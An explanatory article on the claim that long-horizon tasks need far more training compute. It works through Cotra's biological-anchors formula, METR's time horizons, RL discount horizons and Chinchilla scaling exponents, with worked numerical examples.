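# Long-horizon tasks and why they may require far more training compute than short-horizon ones

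## The claim and the background it needs

A long-horizon task is one whose outcome appears only after a long series of actions, such as running a company or taking a research project to publication. The outcome of a short-horizon task appears almost immediately. Modern AI systems learn largely by practice and correction, and the length of a task affects how often they are corrected.

A learner that reads text and guesses each next word sees the word the writer used after each guess, so an hour of reading gives it thousands of corrections. Another learner might run a project for a month. It makes thousands of decisions, good and bad, but finds out only at the end whether the project succeeded. To get another result, it has to run another month-long project.

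Some forecasters infer that training an AI system to run month-long projects takes far more computation than training it to predict words, perhaps by many powers of ten. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a short research note on this claim, gives two extremes. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company gives it after months or years. The note puts the two up to a factor of 100 million apart.

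The argument goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters using this approach estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take, then estimate the year in which a developer could afford them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives two reasons for basing a forecast on computation: it is plausibly the main bottleneck, and people can count it, whereas data and algorithms have no standard units. The length of the feedback loop enters the estimate as a multiplier, so an error of a factor of a thousand moves the forecast date by the time the industry takes to make a thousand times more computation affordable. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later and more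 elaborate models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, set their training requirement in the same way.

A second way of forecasting extrapolates from measurements instead of relying on theory. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task each system can complete half the time and plots it against the system's release date. Extending the line to one month gives a forecast of when systems will complete month-long tasks half the time. METR chose a month as its threshold partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, according to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. But in the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the length of task that systems can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of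 computation, so slower growth in computation also slows the growth in task length.

### Parameters, FLOP and training compute

A current AI model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start out random. During training, the model computes an answer to an example, and the training procedure compares that answer with the right one. The procedure then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have given a better answer, and shifts each one a little in that direction. After enough rounds, the model gives good answers to examples it wasn't trained on.

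Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s stands for FLOP per second, the speed at which a chip or a model performs these operations.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. This takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses the same two figures to calculate the compute used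 in its experiments.

GPT-3, for example, was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 3,000 years of reading at human speed. Training its 175 billion parameters took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion) and gave the model about 300 billion corrections, one for every token.

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate performance to the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. They are usually power laws, in which one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power, the scaling exponent. An exponent of 2 means that doubling the second quantity quadruples the first. For language, the most careful large-scale measurement that *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* cites, the Chinchilla study, found that data should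 grow in direct proportion to parameters. A model with twice the parameters therefore needs twice the text and, by the 6-FLOP rule, four times the compute.

### Learning from rewards

Developers can't pretrain a model on the correct next step of a project that no one has done, so for such work they use reinforcement learning (RL), usually after pretraining. The model acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. An attempt is one complete try at a task, from the start to the reward. (Research papers also call this a rollout, episode or trajectory.) On a programming task, for instance, an attempt might consist of reading the code, editing several files and running commands, with a reward of 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

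A reward at the end of an attempt doesn't show which actions earned it. Working that out is called credit assignment. Zhang (2026) treats it as the core bottleneck in RL for language models in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives every token in an attempt the same share of the credit or blame. Zhang considers this crude but workable for shorter attempts. In a long one, a single bad step near the beginning can make the whole attempt fail, and GRPO then gives the dozens of sound steps after it the same penalty.

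Attempts have been getting longer. According to Zhang's figures, an answer to an easy mathematics problem is about 500 tokens long. The model DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 tokens on problems from a hard mathematics competition. In one set-up for repairing software, attempts averaged 64 rounds of action and response and about 131,000 tokens. Other attempts at interactive tasks exceed 500,000 tokens.

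Scaling laws for RL are newer than those for language and rest on smaller experiments. Hilton and colleagues trained models on several video games and on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. They found that performance, measured on a scale they devised, follows a power law in the number of parameters and in the number of interactions with the environment. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026) that RL still lacked a guiding principle for predictable scaling, but the laws they fitted in two game-like environments did predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute.

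### The argument in four premises

For both of the learners above, a trial is any stretch of experience that ends in a single piece of feedback. In an interview with Filan (2021), published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave examples of different lengths. A trial might be a single word, which the model predicts and then sees, a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a college mathematics problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. The longest example is an animal's whole life, where the feedback is whether it reproduces.

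The argument then runs as follows.

1. *Learning needs a number of informative trials that grows with the size of the model.* Training has to find a good value for every parameter, and each verdict supplies only a little guidance, so a model with more parameters needs more verdicts. The trials have to be informative ones: if a project is so far beyond the model that every attempt fails, the failures give it nothing to choose between.

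2. *One trial on a long task costs compute at least in proportion to the task's length.* The model has to work through the whole task before anyone can judge the result, and every token it reads or writes costs its few FLOP per parameter. The AI Futures Project points out that playing a billion video games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours. Running the model faster shortens the wait without reducing the arithmetic. Cotra imagines a model that gets through several years' worth of work on a theorem or a novel in a few hours of real time, and the developer would still pay for all the years.

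3. *The number of trials needed does not fall as tasks lengthen.* A pass or a fail is one yes or no, whether it closes a second of work or a month of it. A longer trial also contains more actions among which to divide the credit, which gives no obvious reason to expect that fewer trials would do.

4. *A model must learn the valuable abilities mainly from long trials.* Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for general readers, explains what is at stake here with the example of an essay. A model could practise writing whole essays, at great expense. It could also practise adding one good sentence to a half-finished essay, and then produce a whole essay by doing that over and over. If running a research project breaks down into short pieces in the same way, cheap short trials will teach it. The premise is that the most important work does not break down like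 this, because some of what makes a project succeed shows only in how the whole of it turns out.

Training compute equals the compute used per trial times the number of trials. If compute per trial rises at least in proportion to the length of the task (premise 2) and the number of trials does not fall (premise 3), then training compute also rises at least in proportion to length. The total is large to begin with because a big model needs a great many trials, whatever their length (premise 1). Premise 4 rules out training a model on short tasks and having it become competent at long ones with little extra compute. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers of Cotra's report found its attempt to estimate the compute needed to try a task the most contentious part of the analysis.

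Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 100 billion parameters, processes 5 tokens per second of experience (close to human reading speed), and needs 100 billion trials regardless of how long each one is. The 6-FLOP rule for pretraining gives a rough estimate of the compute used for each token.

| Length of one trial | Tokens per trial | FLOP per trial | FLOP for 100 billion trials |
|---|---|---|---|
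| 1 second | 5 | 3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10²³ |
| 1 month (30 days) | 13 million | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.8 × 10²⁹ |

Training on one-second trials takes about as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Training on month-long trials takes 2.6 million times as much, because 30 days contain 2.6 million seconds. The ratio doesn't depend on model size or the number of trials, since these are the same in both cases. If a month means 167 working hours instead, the ratio drops to about 600,000.

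If a developer used GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens on month-long projects at this pace, the model would finish about 23,000 projects and receive one verdict on each, compared with the 300 billion corrections it got from reading. A developer whose compute budget started at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and doubled every year would have to wait a little over 21 years to have enough compute for the full 100 billion projects.

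## Five quantities that are called a horizon

Researchers who write about long-horizon tasks measure at least five different quantities, and they call most of them a horizon. These quantities can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same task, but the four premises use a single number for its length.

| Quantity | Unit | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an attempt | Steps or tokens | The task, and how the model goes about it |
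| Discount horizon | Steps | A setting that the developer chooses |
| Reasoning depth | Chained steps | The structure of the problem |
| Effective horizon length | Subjective seconds | The task, the reward and chance |
| Time horizon | Human working time, at a stated success rate | The trained model, and the tasks in the test |

### Attempt length and the discount horizon

The length of an attempt is the number of steps from the start of a task to its end, where a step is one round of observing and acting. For language models, researchers often count tokens instead. In the video game Dota 2, an average game lasts 45 minutes, according to OpenAI (2018). OpenAI Five, the company's system for playing it, acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game, while a game of chess usually ends before move 40.

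The discount horizon is how many steps ahead an RL algorithm counts rewards as consequences of an action. Developers set it through the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm multiplies a reward by γ once for each step that separates it from the action. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step, 0.35 after ten and 0.005 after fifty. With γ = 0.99, it still counts as 0.61 after fifty steps. The weights for all future steps, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Engineers commonly take this sum as the horizon, according to *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026).

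OpenAI quoted horizons as half-lives, meaning the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. Hilton and colleagues used the formula γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), which gives a horizon h about twice the usual 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of γ = 0.99 is therefore a horizon of 69 steps as a half-life, 100 by the usual formula, or 199 by Hilton's. A horizon in steps also depends on how often the system acts. A controller that acts ten times as often takes ten times as many steps in the same ten seconds, and credit for the result must be divided among all of them.

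The discount horizon can be much shorter than the attempt. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman, Chan and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's researchers took an agent trained with a discount horizon of 180 seconds, a fifteenth of an average game, and continued its training with various other horizons. The agent won more often with longer horizons, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished as horizons got longer. Even 12 minutes is only about a quarter of a game. The agent could learn with horizons this short because most of its reward came during play, for things like killing opponents and gaining wealth. The researchers also collected training data every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, without waiting for the game to end.

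γ is a setting of the algorithm, so a developer can change the discount horizon without changing the task. Hilton and colleagues did this in their digit-labelling experiment. Each label earned its reward immediately, but at longer horizons the algorithm also credited that reward to earlier labels that had not affected it. They suggest that γ sets only an upper bound on a more general horizon of the task, which depends on how long rewards lag behind the actions the model is currently learning. That lag may grow during training as the model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

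### Reasoning depth

Reasoning depth is the number of steps that a solver must take in sequence, each using the result of the last, to reach an answer. It can be far smaller than the total amount of work. Someone who adds 1,000 numbers by keeping a running total performs 999 additions in sequence. But 500 people could each add one pair, 250 of them could then add the results in pairs, and so on. The group would still perform 999 additions but would finish in ten rounds, so the depth is 10. A treasure hunt with 1,000 clues, each giving the location of the next, has a depth of 1,000 no matter how many people join in.

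METR makes a similar distinction when it decides what counts as one long task. The definition in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, such as searching ten million words for a few particular items. METR's typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. Its task lengths therefore reflect depth more than volume, although METR measures them in hours and doesn't count steps.

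### Effective horizon length

The argument about training compute rests on Cotra's quantity, effective horizon length. The AI Futures Project quotes her definition of it as the average amount of data the model must process before anyone can judge, with a chosen degree of certainty, "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance". A perturbation is a small change to the parameters. Training is a long series of such changes, so effective horizon length measures how much experience is needed during training to distinguish a good change from a bad one.

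Cotra measures effective horizon length in subjective seconds. Epoch AI defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is three or four words of text, however fast the hardware runs. A model that reads 3,500 words in one real second has covered about 1,000 subjective seconds. At 5 tokens per subjective second, each of the 131,000-token software repair attempts that Zhang reports lasts a little over seven subjective hours. Epoch AI suggests that for a question like "is this sentence true or false?", the effective horizon length might be the length of the sentence. Cotra's range runs from 1 subjective second to 1 billion, or about 32 subjective years.

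Cotra lists sparse reward, as well as delay, among the things that lengthen this horizon. An OpenAI experiment on the one-against-one version of Dota 2 shows the effect of sparse reward. The usual reward included points for kills and similar successes. When OpenAI rewarded the agent only for winning or losing, the game was just as long, but the agent received feedback less often. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best agent.

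A noisy or biased reward has a similar effect. If a developer rewards essays based on a hurried marker's opinion, a small improvement in the writing may not show up until the marker has read a great many essays.

Chance also lengthens the horizon, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a small change to a model raises its success rate from 50% to 51%. A developer needs about 20,000 attempts with each version to make that difference twice its standard error, the usual measure of random variation. If the change raises the success rate to 60%, 200 attempts with each version are enough.

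Cotra's remaining item is the input that is rare but very important. A driving system might meet a certain emergency once in 10,000 hours. The emergency lasts only seconds, but a developer who changed only the system's response to it would see no effect in a typical thousand hours of driving.

### Dispute over the units

A reader who commented on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing Cotra's report, was confused about what effective horizon length measures. The definition refers to "how much data", which suggests a unit of information, but Cotra gives the answer in subjective seconds, which suggests a unit of time. The reader guessed that the rate at which a human brain takes in data could be used to convert between them, and objected that the report didn't state this step. The reader also asked why the definition mentions perturbations when the calculation only needs the amount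 of experience in each training example.

In her calculation, Cotra gives this horizon in subjective seconds *per sample*, where a sample is one trial. It is therefore an amount of data per trial, which she converts into time at a human pace.

Cotra places tasks like next-word prediction at the short end of her scale. Taken literally, though, the definition gives even next-word prediction a long effective horizon, because one word of text is almost never enough to tell whether a small change to a model helped. It makes more sense to read the effective horizon as how many times more data a task needs than one with immediate and complete feedback. Hilton and colleagues read it in much this way, as a quantity that is proportional to the data requirement and reflects sparse reward and noise as well as delay.

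Two other readers disagreed about whether the horizon is a property of a task or of a training run. One argued that it belongs to the task, since otherwise Cotra's calculation would not distinguish a model that writes summaries from one that works as a personal assistant. The other took it to be the average amount of experience per sample during training, so that GPT-3 would have a very short horizon because it is corrected after every token. The first reader conceded that the report's wording fits the second interpretation, and explained that the report assumes a developer who trains a model on a single task, in which case the two interpretations agree. They differ for a model that gets nearly all its training from predicting text and a little from long projects, because its average horizon during training is short even though the projects have a long horizon.

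### Time horizon and t-AGI

Time horizon describes what a trained model can do. METR has skilled people do each task in a collection and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model has a time horizon of two hours, METR would expect it to succeed in half its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours.

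METR (2026), in a note on common misreadings, describes the figure as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at that success rate, not the time the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

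The figure also depends on which tasks are used. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks. The same formula gives METR's human testers a time horizon of about one hour, which the AI Futures Project attributes to people giving up on long tasks when the pay is limited.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had proposed a related idea in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and Ngo's "t-AGI" makes it more precise by adding an amount of human time, t. A one-month AGI outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month of working hours per task. Ngo's standard covers many kinds of work, whereas METR reports a success rate on a particular collection of tasks. Both measure AI ability in terms of human working time, and the AI Futures Project notes that its own use of "horizon"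 comes more directly from Ngo's idea than from Cotra's.

The time a task takes a human is a questionable measure of its difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks in what sense Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. The objection is strongest for tasks as different as these. Among similar software tasks, human time could still predict well which ones a model will complete, but that would be no reason to think that two tasks of equal length need equal amounts of training.

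### Five tasks on five scales

The differences are clearest in tasks that are long in one sense and short in another. In the table below, the discount horizon is the one an algorithm would need to connect an action with its reward. Time horizon is a property of a model, not of a task, so the last column gives the human working time that would place the task on METR's scale.

| Task | Attempt | Discount horizon needed | Reasoning depth | Effective horizon length | Human time |
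|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent sums, with a mark after each | Long | Short | Short | Short | Short |
| A one-line decision whose result appears in a year | Short | Short | Usually short | Short, unless chance matters | Short |
| The next word of a finished research paper | Short | Short | Usually short | Short | Usually short |
| A week of debugging, with one-minute tests | Long | Depends on the reward | Long | In between | Long |
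| Founding a company | Long | Long | Long | Long | Long |

The 1,000 sums are a short task repeated to make a long attempt. METR would likewise count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But if the only feedback is whether the whole sheet was free of errors, a model that gets 99.9% of its sums right fails nearly two sheets in three, and the feedback doesn't identify the wrong sums. Grading the whole sheet at once therefore makes the effective horizon much longer without making the arithmetic any deeper.

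In the one-line decision, a model acting as an investor writes "buy" or "sell" and learns a year later whether it was right. The model does no processing during that year, so the wait adds nothing to the training compute. A developer could avoid the wait by using old decisions with known results. The task can still be compute-intensive because chance affects the results. If a small change to the model raises its success rate from 50% to 51%, detecting the improvement takes 40,000 decisions, or 800,000 tokens at 20 tokens each. On the literal reading of Cotra's definition, that is about 44 subjective hours, compared with four subjective seconds for a single decision. The model could make all 40,000 decisions in parallel and learn the results within the same year.

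A research paper may record months of work, but a model that predicts its next word gets feedback after a fraction of a subjective second. Most words are easy to guess from the few before them. Occasionally the next word is the result of a long calculation, and predicting it may require great reasoning depth even though the feedback is immediate. Such words are rare, so by Cotra's list the effective horizon for learning to predict them is longer than for text in general.

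In the week of debugging, a programmer working 40 hours could run up to 2,400 one-minute tests. If each test reliably shows whether the last edit helped, the effective horizon is close to a minute. If the tests miss important faults that appear only in the finished system, the effective horizon is closer to the full week. The reasoning depth is large in both cases because later repairs build on earlier ones.

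Because founding a company is long on every scale, it is both the standard example and a misleading one. Three years is about 100 million seconds, and luck strongly affects whether a company succeeds, so one company's fate is weak evidence of whether its founder's habits were good. Even the human time is hard to define here. METR asks whether a model with a three-year time horizon would do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or do the whole job independently. It says its tasks can't settle this, since none of them involves several rounds of exchange with a person.

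### From a time horizon back to the training

A METR time horizon of 10 hours does not show that the developer trained the model on 10-hour attempts, or that the developer has already used the amount of training compute that Cotra's argument predicts.

The ten hours are the time a person would take to do the task. If the model finishes it in 36,000 tokens, the attempt lasts two subjective hours at 5 tokens per second, and perhaps a few minutes by the clock. The model also need not have practised on tasks of that length. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned only by predicting text, yet METR puts its time horizon at about a second. Later models have much longer horizons, but the AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that training was still perhaps 90% next-token prediction and 9% short exercises such as simple coding problems. If that guess is roughly right, much of these models' ability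 to complete long tasks came from short trials.

Training on longer attempts also doesn't guarantee a longer time horizon. A developer could train a model on attempts that each consist of ten subjective hours of independent sums, and the model's time horizon might not change. The model might also fail every attempt and learn nothing.

Growth in time horizons therefore can't confirm or refute Cotra's claim by itself, because METR would measure the same 10-hour horizon whether a model reached it after training almost entirely on short trials or only after a huge number of long ones. The first case would count against premise 4, that valuable abilities come mainly from long trials, and the second would support it.

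## The formula that turns horizon length into training compute

Cotra's formula multiplies the compute for one trial by the number of trials:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs in one subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so F × H is the compute for one trial. The number of trials is K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters, K is a constant and α (alpha) is a scaling exponent.

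The formula reflects all four premises. The compute per trial rises in proportion to H (premise 2). The number of trials rises with P (premise 1) and doesn't depend on H (premise 3). Premise 4 affects the choice of H, because a developer who could teach the valuable abilities through short trials could use a small H.

### Where the numbers came from

F starts from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, of how much arithmetic it would take to run a human brain. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing counts as 1 to 10 FLOP, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra's central estimate assumes that the brain does no more than this, though she told Filan that people usually object that it must be doing more somewhere. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the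 inside of a neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total.

She then adjusted for the difference between brains and machines. She divided by about ten because a transformative model wouldn't need to do everything a brain can. She then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are less efficient than eyes. The result is F = 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, with an uncertainty of several powers of ten.

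To get from F to P, Cotra estimated how much computation each parameter accounts for per second. In typical models, a parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP each time the model produces an output. From reading speeds, reaction times and the firing rates of synapses, she guessed that a model working at a human pace would produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second. A model with F = 10¹⁶ would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She leaned towards the lower half of that range, because models with fewer parameters need less data and developers would try to economise, and settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has.

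K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8. Cotra told Filan that she based her central estimate of the scaling roughly on a 2020 study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues, with wide error bars because other kinds of model might scale differently. With α = 0.8, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of trials by about 1.7. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ trials, or roughly two per parameter.

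In the same interview, she explained why the horizon has its own factor. She was willing to assume that future tasks would have about as much ordinary noise in their feedback as the tasks behind the scaling laws, so K could cover that noise. But horizons were already growing, so she wouldn't assume they would stay the same. The discount rates researchers used for Atari games in 2015 implied looking about 7 seconds ahead, and by 2020 those for Dota 2 and StarCraft implied 5 to 10 minutes.

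H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She divided its possible values into three ranges, each covering three powers of ten, and gave every power of ten within a range the same probability.

| Horizon | Range of H, in subjective time | Median H | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
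| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, which must be a slip, because the range spans three powers of ten and has a median of one year only if it starts at 12 days (a million seconds). The full scale runs from close to the shortest horizons used in training in 2020 to longer than our ancestors took to grow up and reproduce.

The three compute figures don't quite fit together either. Only H differs between the rows, and its median rises about a thousandfold from each row to the next, so the compute should too. Cotra's figures rise about 3,000-fold per row, while Epoch AI's, which are 10³² for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones, rise about 300-fold. Both versions look like roundings of 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷, which would fit the medium figure. Multiplying the central values of the factors gives totals about seven times higher still,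 probably because Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of single numbers. These discrepancies are small compared with the six or seven powers of ten between short and long horizons.

### A smaller case: learning a new video game

Cotra also applied the formula to a more modest model, one that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and chose F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹.

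One trial then takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The number of trials is 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion. Multiplying the two gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she rounds to 2 × 10²⁵. (Her printed formula has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters belongs. That would give 4 × 10²⁶, so her result follows only with 3 × 10⁹.)

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, the training would cost about $200 million. Few companies would pay that for a model that learns video games, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had built one. The 65 billion hours of play come to about 7.4 million subjective years, compared with 400,000 for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system.

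Changing only the horizon gives the following.

| H | Trials | Training compute | Cost at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 65 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | $65,000 |
| 1 hour | 65 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $230 million |
| 1 year | 65 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $2 trillion |

AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with about a sixtieth of GPT-3's parameters would take less than a tenth of that at a one-second horizon, and about two million times AlphaStar's compute at a one-year horizon.

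### How much more data a larger model needs

Under Premise 1, the number of trials must grow with the size of the model, and α measures how fast. Cotra told Filan that machine learning theory had long suggested α ≈ 1, meaning that data grows roughly in proportion to parameters. Curve fitting shows why, since it takes two points to fix the two adjustable numbers of a straight line, its slope and height, and ten points to fix a curve with ten adjustable numbers.

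The experiments available in 2020 gave a wide range of values for α. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied 0.37 or 0.74, depending on which measurements one used, while an earlier study of various tasks by Hestness and colleagues pointed to 1.39. These differences matter because Cotra's model is much larger than any model in the experiments. The table shows how much more data a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need than one the size of GPT-3.

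| α | Increase in data |
|---|---|
| 0.37 | 16 times |
| 0.74 | 250 times |
| 0.8 (Cotra) | 390 times |
| 1 | 1,700 times |
| 1.39 | 31,000 times |

The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), narrowed the range. Its researchers trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, and found that data should grow in proportion to parameters. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

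One of the study's methods was to fit a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

Loss = E + A/P^a + B/D^b

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, so with a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The best split is where shifting a little compute between the two no longer helps, which happens when a × A/P^a equals b × B/D^b. The best D is therefore proportional to P raised to the power a/b, so Cotra's α corresponds to a/b. As *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out, this is 1 only if the two exponents are equal. The study's fitted exponents were close to equal, which is why, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the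 best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale.

After nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, shared the study with other researchers, Jacob Hilton replied that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra's forecast implied, because her exponent was too low by 0.2 and 100,000 to the power of 0.2 is 10. Using the rule of thumb in her formula gives about the same answer. At 20 trials per parameter, counting each token as a trial, the model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ trials, nine times as many as before. The video game model is hardly affected, needing 60 billion trials instead of 65 billion, because the two rules give the same number at about 4 billion parameters.

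nostalgebraist thought the news mattered less than this suggests, since Cotra had already given substantial probability to an exponent of 1 or more. The same discussion brought out an oddity in her method. The Chinchilla study found a cheaper way to reach any given level of performance, which ought to bring powerful AI closer. In Cotra's calculation it pushes the date back, because the brain fixes the number of parameters and the new recipe only adds data.

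Later work mostly supports an exponent near 1. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the study's fitted formula, notes that other groups had also found data and parameters growing at about the same rate. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes a theory in which both exponents in the loss formula are one third, and finds that the Chinchilla data agree with its prediction that the best model size grows as the square root of compute. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' different result to details such as how to count parameters and how to tune the training procedure.

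But Videau and colleagues also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters isn't constant. They fitted a formula in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, and it predicted the results of larger runs better than the Chinchilla formula did. The best ratio fell as compute grew in one collection of training runs and rose in another. Their fits give a value for Cotra's α of about 0.8 on the first collection, which matches her own figure, and about 1.2 on the second. For a model scaled up from GPT-3's size to Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the second exponent requires about 20 times as much data as the first. The largest model in either collection had 25 billion parameters, about a twelve-thousandth of Cotra's number, so nobody knows which trend would hold at that size.

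All these studies measure the amount of data that uses compute most efficiently for a model of a given size, not the minimum the model needs. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger P makes A/P^a smaller, so a larger model can reach the same loss with less text than a smaller one. Developers often train on more text than the most efficient amount. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, because extra training is worthwhile if it produces a small model that is cheap to run. Premise 1 is therefore well supported as a rule for using compute efficiently on text, but less well supported as a claim that a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs hundreds of trillions of trials to become useful. If each trial took a subjective year, developers would have a strong reason to find out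 how few were enough.

### The case for long horizons

Even the widest of these disagreements about α changes the compute estimate by only a few powers of ten, while H spans nine. Cotra guessed that short-horizon training could automate more than 5% of paid work, and gave customer service calls as an example. A call lasts a few minutes, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Her case for horizons of months or years concerns transformative AI and rests mainly on meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning.

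She begins by defining a transformative model as one that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. A model could do that by taking over a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of scientific research. In both cases it would keep encountering things that weren't in its training data, and few people would be able to keep up and teach it. So it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does.

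Developers can get around this for some skills. A company has to train each new employee separately, but a developer can train a model once, at enormous expense, and then copy it. Inefficient learning may be affordable for a skill that millions of copies will use. A developer could also train directly on research projects instead of on the ability to learn, but that might not shorten the horizon much. A scientist who works 40 hours a week and gets one clear result a year spends about 2,000 hours on it, or 7 million seconds, which is still within Cotra's long range. Copying also doesn't help with a problem that nobody has worked on before, because there is no large stock of experience to train on. This part of her argument therefore holds better for frontier research than for most jobs.

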